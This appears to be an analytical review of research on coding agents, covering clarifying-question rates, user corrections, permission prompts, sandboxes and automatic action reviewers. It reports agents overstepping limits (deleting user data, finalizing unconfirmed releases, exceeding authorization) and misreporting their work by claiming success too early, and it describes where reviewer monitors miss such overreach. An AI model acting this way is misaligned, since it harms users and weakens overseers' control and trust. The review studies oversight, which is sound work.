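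A fairer comparison would use Anthropic's average over all tasks, which its written findings do not include. Anthropic reports in general terms that Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and people interrupt at least 5% of turns at every experience level the study describes. Claude Code's average is therefore probably above 5%. SWE-chat's rate is still lower, but the difference could be only a couple of percentage points, which plain-text questions could plausibly account for.

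The median Claude Code turn lasted less than a minute in SWE-chat's first release and about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, so SWE-chat's work does not appear to be unusually easy overall. The mismatch probably comes mainly from comparing one study's average with the other's most difficult category.

### Timing, users and settings

A change in Claude over time is unlikely to be the main reason. Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026, overlapping with the first release of SWE-chat, which covers January to March 2026. Baumann and colleagues found that the rates were fairly stable over those three months. The first release still had the lower question rate of the two, at 1.4%. Newer models could have affected the second release, but they can't explain a gap that already existed in the first.

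SWE-chat covers 589 people who develop software in public and chose to publish their sessions, with an average of about 30 sessions each. Anthropic's later study drew about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, fewer than two per person. A few heavy users can therefore shift SWE-chat's rates in a way they could not shift Anthropic's. SWE-chat also doesn't cover work on companies' private code, and the employees who do that work may behave differently from early adopters of a new recording tool.

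These differences may lower the question rate, but that is conjecture. SWE-chat's developers may be experts whose instructions are so precise that Claude has little left to ask. The paper's classifier labels 39.2% of analyzed sessions "expert nitpicker", its category for users who make precise, targeted corrections. But Kim and colleagues found that 88% of the 718 requests they kept just stated the problem or feature, with at most a few extra details such as a link. Only 5.4% of the bug-fix requests described what the software should do instead. An agent can work out some of the missing detail from the code, but the requests left plenty of room for questions.

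Experience with the product does not explain the pattern well either. Based on Anthropic's findings, we would expect experienced users to interrupt about 9% of turns, but these developers interrupt 4.5%, slightly less than the new users in Anthropic's data.

About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository where Entire develops the recording tool, which is a weakness in a dataset meant to represent developers in general. But this cannot explain much of the gap. Even if those sessions contained 16% of the turns and Claude never asked a question in them, the rate in the remaining turns would be only about 4.0%.

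Autonomy settings are a plausible cause of the lower question rate, but there is no direct evidence so far because neither study reports question rates by setting. Claude Code's auto mode discourages clarifying questions, so a group that used it heavily would see fewer of them. The division into human-only, collaborative and vibe coding sessions does not show which setting was used, because it depends on who wrote the code rather than on who approved the agent's actions.

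### Sessions that were never saved

SWE-chat also lacks many sessions in which the developer gave up. By default, Entire makes a permanent record only when the developer makes a commit, which is a saved change to the project. If the developer discards the agent's work without committing anything, the transcript doesn't reach the public repository. An earlier version of Entire had a setting that saved a record after each agent response, but a later description by Entire mentions only the default method.

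This could bias the measured question rate in either direction. The true rate is higher than 3.4% if developers abandoned sessions because Claude kept asking questions, and lower if they abandoned them because Claude guessed wrongly without asking. Some lost sessions probably involved no failure, such as a conversation about how a program works that led to no code changes.

Missing sessions could explain a large gap only if they were very different from the rest. The paper's estimate of how lost sessions would affect its success ratings covers losses of up to 30%. If 30% of all turns were missing, Claude would have had to ask a question in 8.7% of the missing turns for the true overall rate to be 5%, and in about a quarter of them for it to be 10%.

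The human-only sessions, in which the developer committed code but none of it came from the agent, offer a weak check on this. Claude asked questions in them about as often as in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the committed code. If rejected work usually followed an unusual number of questions, the two rates would probably differ. The check is weak because many human-only sessions didn't need code from the agent.

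### Errors in the model-assigned labels

SWE-chat's question and interruption rates come from marks in the log, such as the name of the question tool, but its pushback rate depends on a model's judgment. For the first release, two of the researchers independently labeled whether the user was pushing back in 90 user messages and agreed on 94% of them. They then settled their disagreements to produce 100 reference labels. The model they chose for the full dataset, Qwen 3.5 9B, matched 79% of those labels. GPT-5.4 matched 83% but was much more expensive to run because the model has to read the whole preceding conversation for each message.

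Because the labels are only 79% accurate, the true pushback rate could be well above or below the measured 46%. If every error were a false alarm, the true rate would be about 25%, and if every error were a missed complaint, it would be about 67%. If the model were equally accurate on messages with and without pushback, the errors would largely cancel and the true rate would be about 43%. The accuracy estimate is based on only 100 reference labels, so the real value could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. These calculations assume that the labels in the second release are about as accurate as those in the first.

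The comparison between writing code and explaining or testing it also depends on labels assigned by a model. When the researchers tested how well models sort prompts by purpose, the best one matched the human labels 76% of the time, about as often as the two human annotators agreed with each other. Random labeling mistakes put some requests for code among the requests for explanations and vice versa, which makes the two groups look more alike. The true difference in how often Claude asks may therefore be larger than the difference between the published rates of 6.8% and 2.7%.

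## How often users correct agents, and whether a question would have helped

In SWE-chat, users push back after nearly half of Claude Code's turns, while Claude asks a clarifying question in about 3% of them. A correction shows that the user did not get what they wanted, but a question would have helped only if the agent lacked something the user could have told it. In the largest study of such breakdowns, vague or incomplete instructions caused about 15% of them. A broader count that includes every misread request and all unrequested work reaches about a third.

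### Breakdowns in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. About 28% of them came from SWE-chat, so the results are not independent of SWE-chat's pushback figures. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories in the project folder. Most SpecStory sessions took place in an IDE (integrated development environment), a code editor where the agent works beside the developer's open files. The SWE-chat sessions took place on the command line.

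In the study, misalignment means that the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer corrected it or pushed back. If a developer quietly rewrites bad code by hand, the log contains no complaint, so the study doesn't count it as misalignment.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn eight may concern an instruction from turn three. It recorded each breakdown with quotations, then made a second pass to discard records that the quotations did not support. It kept 16,118 of 29,896 records. Two human experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of those genuine.

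About 4% of the records discarded in the second pass, or nearly 600, criticized the agent's style of working, for instance because it "should have asked first", when the developer had expressed no such preference. Discarding them makes sense in a study of complaints, but it means the results leave out every missed question that the developer didn't notice or didn't mind.

| Type of breakdown | Share of episodes | Would a question have helped? |
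|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint the developer had set | 38.3% | Rarely, because the agent usually had the instruction already |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Often |
| Misreporting its own work, such as claiming success too early | 22.6% | No, the agent needed to check |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Rarely |
| Misdiagnosing the project or the bug | 11.6% | Sometimes, but files and error messages often hold the answer |
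| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Often, if the agent asked before doing the extra work |
| Running malformed commands | 2.9% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% since about 30% of episodes have more than one label. The last column is an inference from the study's definitions and examples, because the researchers did not rate whether a question would have helped.

In 90.5% of breakdown episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse.

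The logs show a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, but many of the others probably ended well too, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm fixes. Among the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5% of cases, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The 3.0% figure is weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study excluded mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained.

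### Which breakdowns a question could have prevented

Misread requests are the clearest candidates for breakdowns where a question might have helped. In 44% of them, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with a plausible guess. Across all types of breakdown, GPT-5.4 attributed 15.4% to vague or incomplete instructions. Counting every episode in which the agent misread the request or went beyond it gives about 33%, but this is generous because an agent can also misread a clear request.

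Neither figure is precise. The log did not show the cause for 27% of episodes. The two human annotators agreed on the cause 65% of the time, less often than on any other label, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answers in 72% of cases.

Some breakdowns involved a constraint that the developer hadn't thought to state. In one session, a developer wanted help enabling passwordless login. The agent changed the cloud configuration, which recreated the store of user accounts, and the developer later said that this had destroyed user data. Tang and colleagues classify the episode as a constraint violation, but they say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. A request for approval before the first deletion would probably have saved the data. In most of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes, the agent similarly went ahead without authorization, for example by finalizing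 a release that nobody had confirmed. Requests for approval might therefore prevent only a small share of breakdowns, but some of the worst ones.

Asking the developer a question would not have caught the simpler errors. One agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's command-line shell did not accept, though it could have checked which shell it was using. Another reported that all ten parts of a task were complete, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column. That agent needed to run the feature. In some episodes, the agent violated the developer's instructions by continuing to ask for confirmation.

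Questions would probably prevent a smaller share of breakdowns on the command line than in an IDE. Vague instructions caused 11.2% of breakdowns on the command line and 17.7% in IDEs, while constraint violations made up 49.5% on the command line and 32.3% in IDEs. Breakdowns were also rarer on the command line, at about 5 per 100 user turns compared with 13 in IDEs. That works out to roughly 0.6 command-line breakdowns from vague instructions per 100 user turns. In SWE-chat, Claude Code already asks questions more often than that.

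That number is probably too low, because the method favors clear cases. SWE-chat counts pushback in about 46 of every 100 turns, partly because it labels each message separately, while Tang and colleagues can count several complaints about one problem as one episode. If vague instructions also caused 11% of the pushback in SWE-chat, they would account for about 5 corrections per 100 turns. The estimate of visible missed questions varies about ninefold with the definition of a correction.

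### Requests that take shape during the work

Users often ask for changes even when the agent has understood them. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) classified 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 IDE sessions. The sessions come from the same SpecStory archive, so the two studies overlap. Of the messages, 24.8% asked the agent to adjust or refine existing code, 7.2% redirected it because its output ran but missed the developer's intent, and 5.9% asked for something new.

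Of the messages that redirected the agent, 43% also asked for a modification, but only about one modification request in eight also redirected the agent. The classifier is imperfect, but only large errors would reverse this result.

The researchers attribute the constant revision partly to agents that strayed from what the developer wanted and partly to goals that changed. One developer asked whether the project could convert back to a library. Another had added a field to the server and wanted the user interface to match. A question at the start of the session would not have revealed a wish the developer formed later or a fact that was not yet true. Some of the pushback in SWE-chat probably also came from changes that an early question would not have revealed.

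Developers also tell agents when to ask questions. About 6% of messages specified how the agent should behave, with examples ranging from "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me" to "you decide". Whether an agent is wrong to guess without asking therefore depends on which instruction it was given.

### Silence after a pull request

Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot cloud agent created between August and November 2025. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review before merging them into the main code. For each one, a developer assigned Copilot an issue, such as a bug report, and the agent worked alone for a median of about 15 minutes. A developer who wanted more work from it then had to tag @copilot in a comment.

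Nobody intervened in 58% of the pull requests. When developers did intervene, the median was two rounds of feedback and further work, and the maximum was 25.

The 58% includes pull requests that developers changed themselves or closed without merging, so it is not a success rate. The study's other figures imply that developers merged about 22% of all pull requests without giving Copilot feedback or changing the code. They merged another 14% after changing the code themselves, and closed the remaining 22% without merging them. Developers therefore accepted Copilot's work unchanged in fewer than four out of ten of the cases where they gave no feedback. In one closed pull request, Copilot had edited 14 files, and the developer left no comment and later fixed the issue themselves by editing two.

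A dissatisfied developer is more likely to complain in a live session than on a finished pull request. In a live session, the user is already talking to the agent and has to send another message to get anything more from it, so dissatisfaction tends to appear in the log. A maintainer who returns to a finished pull request can close it, edit it or assign the issue again without explaining what was wrong. Users in live sessions may also give up without complaining, so their silence doesn't prove they were satisfied, but it is better evidence of satisfaction than silence on a pull request.

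The count also misses feedback that doesn't tag the agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that only about 26% of human review comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an agent. It also cautions that maintainers may inspect the code without leaving a comment.

Copilot's rate does not apply to other agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by hand and found rounds of feedback or changes made by reviewers in 29 of 49 from Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex may have needed less correction, or its users may have corrected it in a private session before the pull request was opened.

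Sohail and colleagues closely read 20 Copilot pull requests and listed 36 interventions in them. Eight supplied requirements or scope missing from the original issue, and these are the cases where a question from Copilot was most likely to have helped. But some of these eight were new requests, such as adding integration tests to what had begun as a version update. Another eight suggested a simpler or different design, and six asked Copilot to fix a failure that it had caused or should have noticed. The researchers chose the 20 pull requests as illustrations, so these counts are not estimates for Copilot in general.

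In a larger set of pull requests, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi et al., 2026) found that most interventions on agents' work were guidance, which included enforcing a project's conventions and explaining its context. This suggests that the agents lacked local knowledge. A question might have brought out some of it in advance, if the agent had known which convention to ask about.

### Two small studies of what people and agents said

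An older study suggests that developers often can't say in advance what the agent will need. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor on 33 issues in projects they knew (*Sharp Tools*, also published as *Why AI Agents Still Need You*). The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. Developers stopped the agent early after 11% of prompts, and 52% of their prompts for code changes asked it to refine earlier changes.

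Developers supplied expert knowledge of the project in 49% of prompts for new changes but in 65% of prompts for refinements. Seeing a flawed attempt apparently reminded them of things they had not thought to mention. A question might have done the same, but only if it was fairly specific. The agent ended 62% of its responses by suggesting a next step, and developers took up only 7% of these suggestions. Many suggestions were vague or proposed moving on while the current code still needed repair. The suggestions that got a reply were more specific.

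In a more recent set of logs, an agent asked questions of limited use. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, analyzed 16 long sessions from June to August 2026 in which people guided agents that were speeding up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. People sent 162 messages, and one of the researchers classed 19 of them as corrections. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current state.

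Stopping was often the wrong choice. In one case the agent had concluded that a hardware limit prevented further progress. The human asked whether the limit was real, and after more work the kernel's speed rose from 84% to about 95% of the competing program's. Every large gain in the sessions followed a human question that prompted the agent to look somewhere new or challenged a limit it had claimed, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. The agent lacked a reason to doubt its own conclusions, and more questions like the 24 would not have provided one.

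This is one team's work on one unusual task, and the team set out to show the value of human questions. It still gives a reason to interpret question rates carefully, because an agent can raise its rate by repeatedly asking whether it may stop.

### From a correction to a missed question

For a correction to show that the agent should have asked, all of the following must be true:

1. The user wanted this from the start and did not think of it after seeing the result.
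2. The agent lacked the information and could not have found it in the conversation, in the code or by running a test.
3. Something could have alerted the agent to the gap before it acted.
4. The user could have answered at that point.
5. The agent would have used the answer correctly.
6. Asking whenever such a gap appeared would have cost the user less than correcting the wrong guesses.

A question would probably have helped in one case from the study of 20,574 sessions. A developer working on a page of memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The developer seems to have expected page controls. Both designs are common, so the agent had reason to notice the choice, and the developer could have settled it in a few words. Arguably, though, "paginate" normally means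 separate pages, and the agent should have built those without asking.

A question may not have helped in one interruption that Baumann and colleagues describe. A user asked Claude Code to update a README, the file that introduces a project, and it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. If the user had nothing to add, a question would have produced no new information. The most common reason for interruptions that Anthropic reports, at 32%, combines corrections like this one with messages that supplied missing technical details, so that figure can't be read as the share of interruptions where the agent should have asked a question.

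Even when information was missing, the agent may not have been able to tell. One participant in Kumar and colleagues' study complained that the agent "never stopped thinking it knew how to solve the problem". An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, even if it has been told to ask when unsure.

An answer doesn't guarantee better work, either. In one of the Copilot cases, a developer asked for the name "File" instead of "FileObject", then closed the pull request and assigned the issue again. Copilot repeated the mistake, and its third attempt was still wrong about the name even after the developer rewrote the issue's title to make it clear. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated user, found that agents' remaining failures rarely happened only because they didn't elicit information. Agents also introduced bugs and forgot requirements.

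Whether asking saves time depends on how many questions it takes to prevent one correction. Suppose that answering a question takes the user one minute and correcting a wrong guess takes five. Asking then saves time only if more than one question in five prevents a correction. If a correction takes 30 minutes, one in 30 breaks even. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing clarifying questions, aims to raise this share by keeping only questions whose answers would change what the program does. Attention matters as well as time. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that many considered supervising agents mentally demanding, even though most said that agents reduced their workload.

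Whether an agent should ask about a vague request or guess can therefore depend on the setting. A typical Claude Code turn lasts less than a minute, so a user who is watching can often correct a harmless wrong guess about as quickly as they could have answered a question. Copilot typically works for a quarter of an hour before anyone looks at the result, so a wrong guess wastes more time. But the developer may be doing something else, and a question could leave the agent waiting longer than the work would have taken.

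## Permission prompts and the effect of autonomy settings

Changing one setting can greatly reduce the number of permission prompts, even with the same model doing the same work. When OpenAI staff let an automatic reviewer handle Codex's requests, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often. Claude Code users who still get prompts approve nearly all of them, but we can't tell from the approval rate whether they read what they approve. When Anthropic tested this in an experiment, most people approved a dangerous command, although the conditions probably made them less careful than they would be in their own projects.

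### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions

In Codex's default setting, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands inside the sandbox. Anything else, including many ordinary network requests and short scripts, has to wait for the user's approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. Under manual approval, all 720, or about one action in 14, would have interrupted the user.

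In Auto-review mode, a separate agent judged the 720 requests instead. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

| Per 10,000 actions | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox on the reviewer's approval | 0 | 713 |
| Denied, but Codex continued another way | 0 | 4 |
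| Stopped for a human | 720 | 3 |

Dividing 720 by 3 gives a 240-fold reduction, which OpenAI reports as "roughly 200x". Rounding matters with so few stops, because an average of 3.4 per 10,000 actions would also appear as 3 but would make the reduction 212-fold. The reduction also depends on Codex recovering from some denials without asking the user. If it had asked after all seven denials, the reduction would have been only about 100-fold.

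OpenAI's two approval rates use different denominators. The first, 99.1%, is the share of requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved. The snapshot's counts, 713 out of 720, give 99.0%, probably because of rounding. The second, 99.93%, is the share of all actions that the reviewer did not deny, or 9,993 out of 10,000. This rate would be high even with a strict reviewer, because 93% of actions never reach the reviewer. If the reviewer denied one request in ten, the second rate would still be 99.28%.

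The 99.1% comes from a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions from March 2026, in which the researchers compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. The figure therefore shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions users would approve, but it does not measure how often the reviewer allows actions they would refuse.

OpenAI labels the snapshot "illustrative" and cautions that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox configuration. The reduction is particularly sensitive to the reviewer's denial rate. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it sees. If Codex's reviewer denied 4% of requests and Codex still recovered from four denials in seven, the 720 requests would lead to about 12 stops, a 58-fold reduction.

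The baseline of 720 prompts may also be too high. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users can approve a type of action for the rest of the session, so ten similar requests may produce fewer than ten prompts. Users can also write rules that let certain commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. If such approvals and rules had already covered half of the 720 requests, the reviewer would have reduced human stops by a factor of about 120 instead of 240. Either reduction is far larger than any difference in question rates between the studies of Claude Code.

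### What a sandbox removes

A sandbox can reduce prompts without anyone reviewing the agent's actions, because it limits the damage a command can do and so reduces the need for user approval. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones (*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, February 2026). Anthropic found a larger effect in Claude Code, where a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% (*How we contain Claude across products*, May 2026).

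The two products probably differed in how often they asked for approval before sandboxing, so this comparison doesn't show that Claude Code has the better sandbox. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every write, shell command and network request. Cursor already had an allowlist of commands that the agent could run without asking, so some of the easiest prompts to remove may have been gone before the sandbox arrived. The percentages also don't show how often agents stop. A drop from 10 stops per session to 6 is a 40% reduction, and so is a drop from 10 stops per hundred sessions to 6.

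The two sandboxes have similar limits. According to *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor's forum announcement of the feature, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer's files but can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they can't use the network. If the agent needs to write elsewhere or use the network, it can ask to leave the sandbox, and the user has to approve. Users can also let commands reach the network automatically, which removes another group of prompts, or choose "Ask Every Time", which requires approval for every action.

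Cursor built the sandbox partly because users' allowlists were too broad. A user might allow "find", for example, because searching for files seems harmless, but the command can also delete files or run other programs.

### What users approve and refuse

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may have become less attentive, but Claude may also have proposed fewer commands that deserved a refusal. The group of users who still saw prompts had probably changed as well, since auto mode became available during this period.

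Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too. If 5 of every 1,000 prompts were for dangerous commands, a user who approved 97% of prompts would refuse 30, which could include all 5 dangerous commands or none.

Automatic reviewers approve requests about as often as people do. Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, and Cursor's approves about 96%, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't paying attention. To distinguish careful from careless approval, researchers need to know whether reviewers approve dangerous commands.

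Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. This shows that habit alone doesn't make them approve everything. Anthropic has argued that users want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy more than over individual steps.

But rejecting a plan often means something different from refusing a command, because a plan gives the user much more to discuss than a prompt to run the project's tests. A user who likes most of the plan but wants a different database would choose "No, keep planning", the option that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists for requesting changes. If every plan eventually gets approved and each version Claude proposes has a 39% chance of rejection, users see an average of 1.6 versions per plan.

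Plans also come up less often than permission prompts. In a hypothetical session with one plan and 50 permission prompts, we would expect users to reject 0.4 plans and refuse 1.5 commands. They would refuse more commands in total, even though they are more likely to reject any given plan.

### How users remove prompts themselves

Many users had already turned off much of the prompting before Anthropic changed the default. In the August figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts. This is within the range of roughly 20% to 40% for full auto-approval in Anthropic's February study. The two measures differ because a user can change the setting after the session starts.

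As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Such a rule isn't necessarily careless, since it may cover only the project's tests.

Many of the rules were much broader, however. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing because a script can delete files or contact a server. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are percentages of those with a rule, about half did, or 24% of all active users.

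Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of Codex users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with approvals switched off.

Users' autonomy settings make approval rates harder to interpret, because the rates only include prompts that users still receive. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a safe command, future approvals of that command are no longer counted, so refusals should make up a larger share of the remaining prompts. When a user who approves everything switches to bypass mode, that user's future approvals are not counted either, which also lowers the rate. The rate could still rise if the most careful users also switched to other settings, or if Claude's requests improved.

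### Automatic review by default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 7 it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscriptions from August 14. Users who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and nothing changed for users whose administrator had set a default.

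Business customers and people who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider initially had to opt in to auto mode, but by late September it had become their default too. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) dates this change to version 2.1.283, and Anthropic's documentation confirms that auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on individual and team plans.

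Some sessions still start with manual prompts because the organization has disabled auto mode or the session uses an older model that doesn't support it. Scripted runs also start in manual mode, but they have no user to ask, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. The same setting can therefore produce dozens of pauses in a terminal session and none in a script.

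Cursor has made its own automatic reviewer the default for new users, and some existing users encountered it in the approval prompt. *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, describes a command approval prompt with a box labeled "Enable Auto-review" already ticked. Approving the command without clearing the box changed the setting for later commands. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands offer a similar switch, but as a separate answer that the user has to choose. A fall in prompts may therefore reflect how the product presents the choice as much as a deliberate decision to supervise less.

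#### When the reviewer says no

When auto mode denies an action, Claude usually keeps working. It receives a reason for the denial and is supposed to look for a safer approach, though it can also ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, but auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the next prompt. The session count resets only after it reaches 20 and triggers a return to manual approval.

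Isolated mistakes by the reviewer should rarely trigger either limit. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. At that rate, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 tool calls, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if each mistake were independent. But mistakes come in groups, because a reviewer that doesn't recognize a company's server may block every attempt to use it. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's infrastructure.

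The payroll company Gusto found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. This is lower than the March test would suggest. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls, as in that test, and the errors were spread evenly, more than a third of sessions with 110 tool calls (about the average in SWE-chat) would contain a mistaken block. Gusto's sessions may have been shorter, the mistakes may have been concentrated in fewer sessions, or the reviewer may have improved.

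A denial also differs from a pause. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats in Cursor's Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. They compare this with some business customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but the improvement can't be calculated from a share of chats and a share of actions.

The 7% and OpenAI's 3 stops per 10,000 actions can describe similar behavior. If each action has a 0.03% chance of causing a stop, about 3% of sessions with 110 actions will contain one, as will about 7% of sessions with 240 actions. Cursor's chats may have been that long, which would make the companies' stop rates per action similar, or they may have been shorter, with Cursor's reviewer interrupting people more often.

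In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts the user when an ask-rule applies and the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project with its file tools. Auto mode also encourages Claude to ask fewer clarifying questions, so switching to it can reduce both permission prompts and the model's own questions. A researcher who compares sessions from before and after the change of default would need to know which setting each session used.

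### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people or the reviewer would catch more dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

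The testers refused in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only the testers or only the reviewer objected, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
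| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little to the reviewer's protection. A system that blocked a command whenever either one objected would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been independent of the reviewer's misses, so the commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too.

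People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking through quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, which would help separate the two explanations.

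Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, testers approved five out of every six commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. If they had kept blocking 17% throughout the session, the reviewer would still have caught more than five times as many.

The setting may largely explain this. The testers were not working in their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. They may reasonably have assumed that the vendor's environment was disposable, and they knew less about its contents than developers know about their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care, and developers in a hurry also have reasons to click quickly.

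Anthropic also chose the test and was justifying a product change announced in the same article. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which may favor a reviewer built to recognize dangerous commands over a person whose advantage is knowing the project. A reviewer could also score 100% by blocking everything, so a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate alongside it. The article gives none for this experiment, but the 0.4% from March suggests that the reviewer was not blocking indiscriminately.

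The reviewer's 89% is broadly consistent with other tests. In March, Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of similar overreach. The 13.6% for people is much less certain, because it comes from one experiment in an artificial setting. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, that would be about 41%, less than half of the reviewer's share.

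Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those doing risky work may have preferred to approve each action by hand. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

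### The case for manual approval

Each tester in the experiment saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate does not show how much testers differ. Every tester might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might read every prompt carefully while the others read none. In the second case, a careful developer would lose protection by handing approvals to the reviewer.

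In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August article still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Some users might do better, judging by the 52 real cases behind the March figure. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught some of these actions at the prompt. The reviewer would have let 17% of the 52 through. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 13.6%, because Anthropic chose the cases partly by whether a person had objected. With so few cases, the reviewer's true miss rate could also be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

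In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and Claude might try to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer has to infer from the conversation whether the user wanted that. A user answering a permission prompt knows what they meant, which even a better reviewer might still be unable to determine.

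In its May post on containment, Anthropic argues that asking for approval is workable in Claude Code because the typical user can read shell commands and recognize a dangerous deletion. It is more doubtful about office workers who use an agent on their desktop, who may not be able to judge such a command even if they read it carefully.

Refusing can also be useful when the action Claude proposes isn't dangerous. For example, it might be about to install a package that the user doesn't want, or edit a file that a colleague is already changing. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At a 3% refusal rate, someone who answers 100 prompts would refuse about three. An automatic reviewer would probably allow many of those actions because it screens for serious harm. The user would then have to interrupt the agent or correct the result afterwards, which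 may take longer than refusing.

If each of the other 97 prompts takes five seconds, the user spends about eight minutes a day on approvals that change nothing. The three corrections might still be worth that time, depending on how hard the mistakes would be to undo.

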